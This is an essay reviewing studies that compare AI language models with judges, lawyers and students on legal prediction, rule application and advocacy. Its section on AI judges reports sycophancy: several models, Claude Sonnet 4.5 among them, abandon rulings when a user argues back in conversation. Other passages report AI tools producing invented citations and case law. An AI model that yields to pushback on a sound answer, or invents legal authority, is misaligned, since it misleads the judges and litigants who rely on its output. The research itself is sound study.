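The experts read the same summaries as the models, so hints of the outcome in the wording may have raised their scores too. But a model trained on thousands of summaries with their outcomes can learn which phrases tend to go with which result, whereas the experts had no such training and no feedback. Their lead over the models in 2024 may therefore be an underestimate. The experts lost in 2026, but it is unclear whether they would lose if both sides had the original claim form and the employer's response.

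Knowing the judge might help both models and legal experts. Steffek reports that a newer tribunal model, which uses the type of decision and the judge's past decisions, has an F-score of 0.652, about 5 points above the best alternative model. Most of the gain was on partial wins and "other" outcomes. He gives no expert score for comparison. A lawyer who often appears before a particular judge would have similar knowledge, but the forecasters in the two expert comparisons were not given the judge's name.

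### Forecasts from documents written before the judgment

Researchers can use documents from the Strasbourg court to measure how much a model's score depends on when its input was written. If an application passes the first checks, the Court may send the government concerned a summary of the applicant's account, with questions about it. It does this for roughly 15 to 20 percent of applications, often years before the judgment. In a 2014 case against Hungary, for example, it asked whether cramped prison conditions amounted to inhuman or degrading treatment.

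In their 2021 experiment, Medvedeva and colleagues trained the same types of model twice on the same cases, once with these early documents and once with the facts section of the final judgment. The models predicted whether the Court would find a violation of at least one human right. For each year, they trained the models only on earlier cases. The table shows the macro F-scores of H-BERT, a version of BERT for long documents.

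| Year of judgment | Training cases | Early document | Facts in final judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 640 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 2017 | 976 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| 2018 | 1,386 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 2019 | 1,806 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| 2020 | 2,264 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

From 2016 to 2019, H-BERT scored 0.16 to 0.28 lower with the early documents than with final judgments. Text length does not seem to explain the gap, because shortening the facts sections made little difference to a simpler model's scores. In 2020, the scores with final judgments fell sharply. Medvedeva and colleagues checked text length, vocabulary and the mix of countries but could not find the reason.

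Leakage does not explain the whole gap. The early document gives only the applicant's side, while the final judgment also includes the government's evidence and anything the Court learned in between. Some of that information would legitimately improve a forecast, but it is not available when the forecast is made. The gap therefore shows how much a score based on final judgments can overstate a model's ability to forecast, but not how much of the overstatement comes from the judges' wording.

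The forecasts were only modestly better than guessing. In 2019, always predicting a violation would have been right in 58 percent of the test cases, and the best model was right in 67 percent. In 2020, always predicting a violation would have been right in 67 percent, and the best model was right in 65 percent. The researchers had trained the models on equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so the models could not learn that violations were more common. More training cases did not clearly help, since models using early documents scored no higher with 2,264 cases than with 640.

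An earlier study from University College London reported in 2016 that its model predicted the same court's decisions with 79 percent accuracy. According to Medvedeva and colleagues, its data included passages in which the Court's own arguments referred to the outcome. Their group's later model, which corrected this and used more data, averaged 75 percent accuracy, but it also relied on text from the final judgments.

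In 2023, Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride reviewed 171 papers on predicting court decisions. Kapoor and colleagues report that only 12 of them, or 7 percent, actually predicted decisions. Most of the others used text that the court wrote after reaching its decision. Medvedeva suggests calling that task *classification* and keeping the word *forecasting* for predictions from documents that existed before the decision. By that standard, the experts and the models in both tribunal studies were classifying decisions.

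*JURI SAYS*, by Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, describes a website that publishes predictions for pending cases at the European Court of Human Rights and later shows them next to the Court's decisions. The predictions were around 70 percent accurate. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, warns that they use only part of what the judges will consider, and that lawyers who rely on them may base their strategy on something other than the merits of the case.

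The Strasbourg experiments did not include human forecasters, so they cannot show whether a human rights lawyer would do better than a model with the same early documents. *ClassActionPrediction* (Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to a fair comparison. It used the complaints that start US class actions, in which one or a few people sue on behalf of a large group. Legal experts predicted only 53 percent of the outcomes correctly, and a language model of that time was about ten percentage points more accurate. So experts can also do worse than a model when the text was written before the judgment, at least if they have only the complaint.

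Human judgment can still improve a forecast at an early stage, as a study by Karl Branting and others of misconduct complaints against American lawyers shows. Medvedeva and colleagues summarize the study, in which models predicted whether the bar association would investigate a complaint or close it. From the complaint's text alone, the best model had a weighted F-score of 0.52. Adding details such as the lawyer's history raised it to 0.55, and adding the codes that intake staff had assigned after reading the complaint raised it to 0.70. This fits Dawes's view that experts are good at recognizing what matters in a case. The codes may also have reflected the staff's own view of whether the complaint deserved an investigation, in which case the model was partly repeating their forecast.

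## Language models tested on legal work

Pretraining on general text may reduce a court's need for its own cases. It was not enough for forecasting in the tribunal studies, where each study's best model had learned from thousands of tribunal decisions. But judges and lawyers spend much of their time on other work, such as applying a known rule to the facts in a file, and a model may need no local cases for that.

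### Applying a rule that is in the file

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) repeated with GPT-4o an experiment previously run on 31 US federal judges, who decided an appeal in a fictional war crimes case. The experiment varied whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically or unsympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. According to a Ukrainian legal news report, Sud.ua's *GPT-5 здобув перемогу над суддями-людьми у юридичному протистоянні*, the model received the facts, both sides' arguments, the relevant law, a summary of earlier rulings and the lower court's decision.

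Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's rulings, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students who had taken part in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran tried rewording the instructions to make the model decide more like a judge, without success.

Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, tested GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, on a case from *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022). The 2022 study gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which of two states' laws applied to a dispute over a car accident. Judges assigned to a Wyoming court had a fixed rule, the law of the state where the accident happened. Those assigned to a South Dakota court had a looser standard, the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. On these facts, that was the state where both parties lived,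 as the French trade article *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* explains. The table shows the scores reported by Sud.ua, grouped by developer.

| Who decided | Answers that followed the law |
|---|---|
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 79% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 92% |
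| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 50% |

A model could score 50 percent without guessing. If it always chose the state where the accident happened, it would be right in every Wyoming case and wrong in every South Dakota case. The judges' figure has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

This is good evidence that pretraining can replace local cases when the governing law is clear and the model is given that law. It also shows how quickly the comparison goes out of date, because OpenAI released GPT-4.1 only four months before GPT-5. GPT-5's training data may have included the answer, since Klerman and Spamann published their experiment years before its release. But GPT-4.1 is also newer than their article, so exposure to the article can't have been enough by itself to produce GPT-5's result.

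The judges did not see a model's answer in either experiment, so neither experiment measured augmentation or complementarity. If the right answer is to follow the law, a judge advised by GPT-5 in the accident case could at best match the model, and would be wrong whenever they overrode it.

### Students and lawyers with AI

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, has run randomized trials of AI help with legal work. In the first, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he and his colleagues assigned law students to do realistic tasks with or without GPT-4. GPT-4 improved the quality of the students' work only slightly and inconsistently, but it helped them finish much faster.

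Newer tools did better in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), a trial with 127 law students and six tasks. Students worked with o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model; with Vincent AI, a legal tool that looks up sources before it answers; or without AI. Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work. On five of the six tasks they also raised productivity, by 34 to 140 percent with o1-preview and 38 to 115 percent with Vincent AI. Productivity combines quality with speed, so a student who earns the same grade in half the time is 100 percent more productive.

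Both trials compared students with and without AI, but neither tested AI alone, so they can show augmentation but not complementarity. An earlier study by Jonathan Choi and Schwarcz, *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (2023), included exams written by GPT-4 alone. With basic prompts, GPT-4 performed at the level of a mediocre student. With the best prompts, it outscored the average student, with or without its help, so the study did not show complementarity. GPT-4's help greatly raised the weakest students' grades and lowered those of the strongest.

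Commercial benchmarks have compared AI tools with lawyers who worked without them. In February 2025 Vals AI, a company that tests language models, published results for seven tasks. At least one AI tool beat the lawyers on four tasks, including summarizing documents and answering questions about them. The lawyers did better at marking up contracts and researching company filings, and the best tool tied with them on writing a chronology. In a second test that October, ChatGPT and three specialist products scored between 74 and 78 percent on US legal research questions, while the lawyers scored 69 percent.

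The first comparison somewhat favors the AI tools because companies chose which tasks to enter, and the best of several tools is more likely to beat one group of lawyers than any single tool is. Neither test included lawyers who used the tools.

Law professors also seem to prefer AI answers to their colleagues'. In a study reported by Stanford University (2026), 16 professors made nearly 3,000 blind comparisons of answers to students' questions about contract law. They rated the AI answers significantly higher and flagged 3.5 percent of them as harmful, compared with 12.1 percent of the professors' answers. Contract law is a favorable subject for a pretrained model, though, because every American law school teaches it and many textbooks explain it. The result is weak evidence of how a model would handle a local rule that few people have written about.

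### Errors that people miss

The trials provide only indirect evidence on how many of an AI's mistakes people catch. In the 2025 trial, compared with students without AI, those with o1-preview handed in more invented material and those with Vincent handed in about the same amount.

These counts cover only the errors that got past the students. Suppose an AI's drafts contain 20 invented citations and the finished memos contain eight. The students caught 60 percent, but someone who grades only the memos can't calculate that share. To measure it, researchers would have to save what the AI showed each student, or plant known errors in a draft and count how many remain in the finished memo.

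Courts increasingly receive filings with invented citations, according to the University of Chicago's account of an April 2026 lecture by Posner. Judges' own offices have missed errors too. In October 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, acknowledged that their staff had used ChatGPT and Perplexity to help draft rulings that the judges later withdrew. Both said that the drafts had gone out before the usual review. Nobody counts the errors that clerks remove in time, so these incidents can't be used to calculate error rates or judge how well the usual review works.

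### Obscure cases and smaller legal systems

Pretraining helps less with law that few people have written about. The best-known evidence is *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), in which Matthew Dahl and colleagues asked four language models from 2023 specific questions about random US federal cases, such as who wrote the opinion and whether one case agreed with another. The models gave false answers between 58 percent (GPT-4) and 88 percent (Llama 2) of the time.

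Models made more errors where less text was available. They did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on cases from district courts, which are the lowest level and handle the most cases. They also did better on cases that later courts had often cited, and on the regions that include New York and California than on those in the middle of the country. A trial judge in Kansas would therefore have had more reason to distrust GPT-4 on a local ruling than on a famous precedent.

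Tools that search a legal database before answering made fewer such errors, but still many. Varun Magesh and others tested several in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) and found false or unsupported statements in about 17 to 33 percent of answers, compared with 43 percent for GPT-4 without a database. They used different questions, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the 58 percent.

The geographical gap persisted a year later. In *Place Matters* (2025), Damian Curran and colleagues took everyday problems from people seeking legal advice online and asked leading models for the relevant law in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. The models invented law at significantly different rates across the cities. When the researchers repeated a question several times, models that kept giving the same answer were less likely to have invented it. A court could use inconsistent answers to decide which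 questions to defer to people, much as Jain and colleagues used repeated runs to choose which sentences people should check.

Language models can compete with human experts even in a less widely spoken language. *GreekBarBench* (2025) tested 13 models on questions from the Greek bar exams, with answers that had to cite the relevant statutes. The best models outscored the average human expert but not the top 5 percent. Another language model marked the answers, and the researchers had checked its marking against that of humans. Exams cover settled law that every candidate can look up, unlike the Kansas judge's problem, a ruling that hardly anyone has discussed.

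All of these models are at least a year old, and the rates for the oldest are out of date. The pattern may persist even as the rates change, because a ruling that nobody discusses remains rare in any training set. The remedy is to give the model the ruling itself, so that it has to apply the ruling rather than recall it. The newest models in the accident case did well at this.

### AI judges and persuasive advocates

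Real case files contain arguments from both sides, and one side may have a much better lawyer. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, tested how much that difference affects an AI judge. To get cases on which competent experts disagree, they chose 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland.

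1. Four models acted as advocates: GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each wrote several arguments for each side of every case.
2. For each trial, the researchers drew a case at random, with arguments from two different advocates.
3. Twenty AI judges, which were different models or the same model with more or less reasoning, decided the case from the facts and the two arguments.

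On average, each advocate argued the stronger side as often as the weaker side. If only the merits mattered, every advocate would win about half the time, so any departure from 50 percent measures the effect of advocacy.

All twenty AI judges were persuadable. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the more persuasive advocate won 58 to 70 percent of the time, depending on the judge. In the most unequal pair, that advocate won 63 to just over 90 percent of the time. The table shows six of the judges. Its first column covers the most unequal pair, and each figure there is based on about 100 trials, so it has a margin of error of up to about 10 points.

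| AI judge | Wins for the stronger advocate | Ruling changed when the order was reversed | Changed by a one-sided argument | Changed by the same argument in a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (chat) | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 72% | 35% | 75% | 90% |
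| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

(Google had withdrawn Gemini 3 Pro before the follow-up tests, so its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced the last three figures in that row.)

The second column comes from rerunning the trials with the parties and their arguments in the opposite order. Order has no legal significance, yet the ruling changed in at least 11 percent of trials. Chance variation explains some of these changes but doesn't seem to explain all of them, because GPT-5.1 gave its most common ruling 93 percent of the time when it saw no arguments.

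For the last two columns, the AI judge first ruled without any arguments and then saw an argument for the losing side. In one version, it saw only the facts and the argument. In the other, the argument came as a user's reply to its earlier ruling. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its ruling in 11 percent of trials in the first version and 55 percent in the second. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with its user. A human judge who debates a case with a chatbot could therefore persuade it to abandon a sound answer and take its agreement as confirmation.

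A low figure in the first column can mean something other than independent judgment. GPT-5-nano has the lowest figure in the table, but its ruling depended on the order of the arguments more than half the time. It probably couldn't distinguish strong arguments from weak ones, so better advocacy had little effect on its rulings.

Judges should be open to some persuasion, because a judge who ignores good arguments isn't giving the parties a hearing. The researchers tried to find out whether the AI judges responded to legal content or to style. When an advocate argued against itself, the version given a summary of the real case's arguments won 51 to 68 percent of the trials across the eight tests, so content mattered, but usually not much.

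Models were harder to persuade on Irish cases than on American ones in 34 of 40 comparisons. Suttle and Lillis had thought that Irish cases might be the easiest, because models presumably know Irish law the least well of the three countries' laws. One explanation is that the models were responding to legal substance, which they could assess better in American cases. But the study used only five cases per country, so the difference may be due to the particular cases chosen.

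No human judges took part, so the experiment can't show whether AI judges are easier to persuade than people. It does suggest that a court could take an easy precaution by running each case in both orders and disregarding the model's answer when the two rulings differ, since an inconsistent answer gives the judge no reason to change her mind. The model could still be wrong when its rulings agree.

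### Marking answers without an agreed key

Testing for complementarity requires deciding what counts as an error, and for split appeals there is no agreed answer. Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates which of two arguments for the same side would be more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, compared with about 90 expected by chance. Both rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, as the AI judges did. The AI judges found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last.

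Researchers who want to score sentencing decisions have no answer key, so they have to choose a substitute. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) used the average sentence that judges gave. Every language model it tested was closer to that average than the judges were, and the study concludes that well-prompted models can give more accurate sentences.

A model that comes closer to the judges' average sentence than individual judges do isn't necessarily better at sentencing. Suppose five judges would give the same offender 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 years, and a model gives 4.5. The judges' average is 4 years, so the model is half a year from it, while the judges are 1.2 years from it on average. But if the right sentence is 2 years, the model is off by 2.5 years and the judges by an average of only 2. Closeness to the average shows that a model is consistent with judges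 as a group, which could still reduce arbitrary differences between sentences, but it can't reveal a mistake that most judges share.

For other questions, the correct answer depends on what ordinary people think. US judges often ask what a word in a contract or statute means to an ordinary speaker, and one federal appeal judge consulted an AI model on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) found that the format of such a question could completely change a model's answer, and that models' answers matched people's only weakly to moderately. A later study tested whether chatbots judge "reasonable" behavior as people do. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) reports that the chatbots did well in some areas but showed worrying trends.

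The choice of answer key can determine whether GPT-5 or the judges score higher. In the accident case, GPT-5 is always right if the key is the formal rule. If the key is what most judges would decide, GPT-5 is wrong wherever most of them depart from the rule, and a judge who overrides it in those cases corrects a mistake.

### Whether a judge should follow the rule

*Formalism* is the view that judges should apply legal rules as written, whatever they think of the result. Its opponents, the *legal realists*, hold that judges also respond to fairness and consequences, and many think judges should. Posner and Saran's results count in favor of AI judges only if formalism is right.

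The case for formalism rests on what people expect of a court. Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* lists accuracy and fidelity among the parts of fair judging. A judge should identify the right rule and apply it even if she dislikes the outcome. Otherwise, two drivers in identical accidents can get different results because they had different judges. If a rule produces bad results, legislators can change it for everyone.

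Posner and Saran are less sure. They argue that an apparent weakness in human judges may be a strength, because judges can depart from a rule that would have a morally or socially bad result. They also note that GPT-4o decided like the students, whom few people would consider qualified to be judges. In his lecture, Posner suggested that models behave this way because their training data contain the official account of law, in which judges explain every ruling by the rules, even when something else influenced them.

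Sympathy for the defendant swayed judges in the war crimes case. A formalist would call this bias, though a realist might consider it mercy. Klerman and Spamann found no evidence that sympathy mattered in the accident case. South Dakota's looser standard gives judges some discretion, so some of the apparent errors there may have been legitimate choices. That explanation is less plausible in Wyoming, where the rule was fixed and some judges still didn't follow it.

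The judges weren't guessing, either. The experiment had eight versions, with seven or eight judges each, and in two of them every judge followed the law. Eight judges deciding by coin toss would all follow the law only once in 256 tries. Something systematic influenced the judges in the other versions, perhaps a preference for one state's law, but the design can't separate that from the effect of having a rule or a standard. To find out whether the judges who departed from the law did so wisely, researchers could ask them for their reasons and show these to other judges who hadn't seen the case.

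*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that even if a model's answer is right, fluent text isn't a legitimate interpretation of the law merely because it resembles one. People accept a judge's opinion because they believe the judge reached it through principled work. Posner similarly doubts that the reasons a model gives actually produced its decision, although legal realists have long had the same doubt about judges. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, reject the claim that models make judging more objective by taking subjective choices away from judges. Someone still has to choose the model and word the question, and those choices can change the answer, as the ordinary-meaning tests show.

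Formalism also offers little help when the rules don't settle a case. GPT-5 applied the law perfectly to an accident with a clear answer. But its successor, GPT-5.1, changed its ruling in about one in six trials when the two sides swapped places in appeals that had divided experienced judges. A judge who saw only one of those rulings would not know it was unstable. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman warn that courts risk relying on language models uncritically, and argue that interface design affects how judges use the models' output.
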